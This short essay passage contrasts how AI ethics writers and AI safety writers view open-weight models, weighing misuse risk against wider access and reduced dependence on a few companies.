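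Ethics and safety writers find it harder to agree on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Safety writers mostly worry that attackers will use them without restrictions or oversight. Ethics writers often care more about who controls AI and who can afford it, and see open models as a way to avoid dependence on a few companies. Both groups could learn what such a model can do from better reliability tests, but they would still have to decide how much risk of misuse to accept in exchange for wider access.
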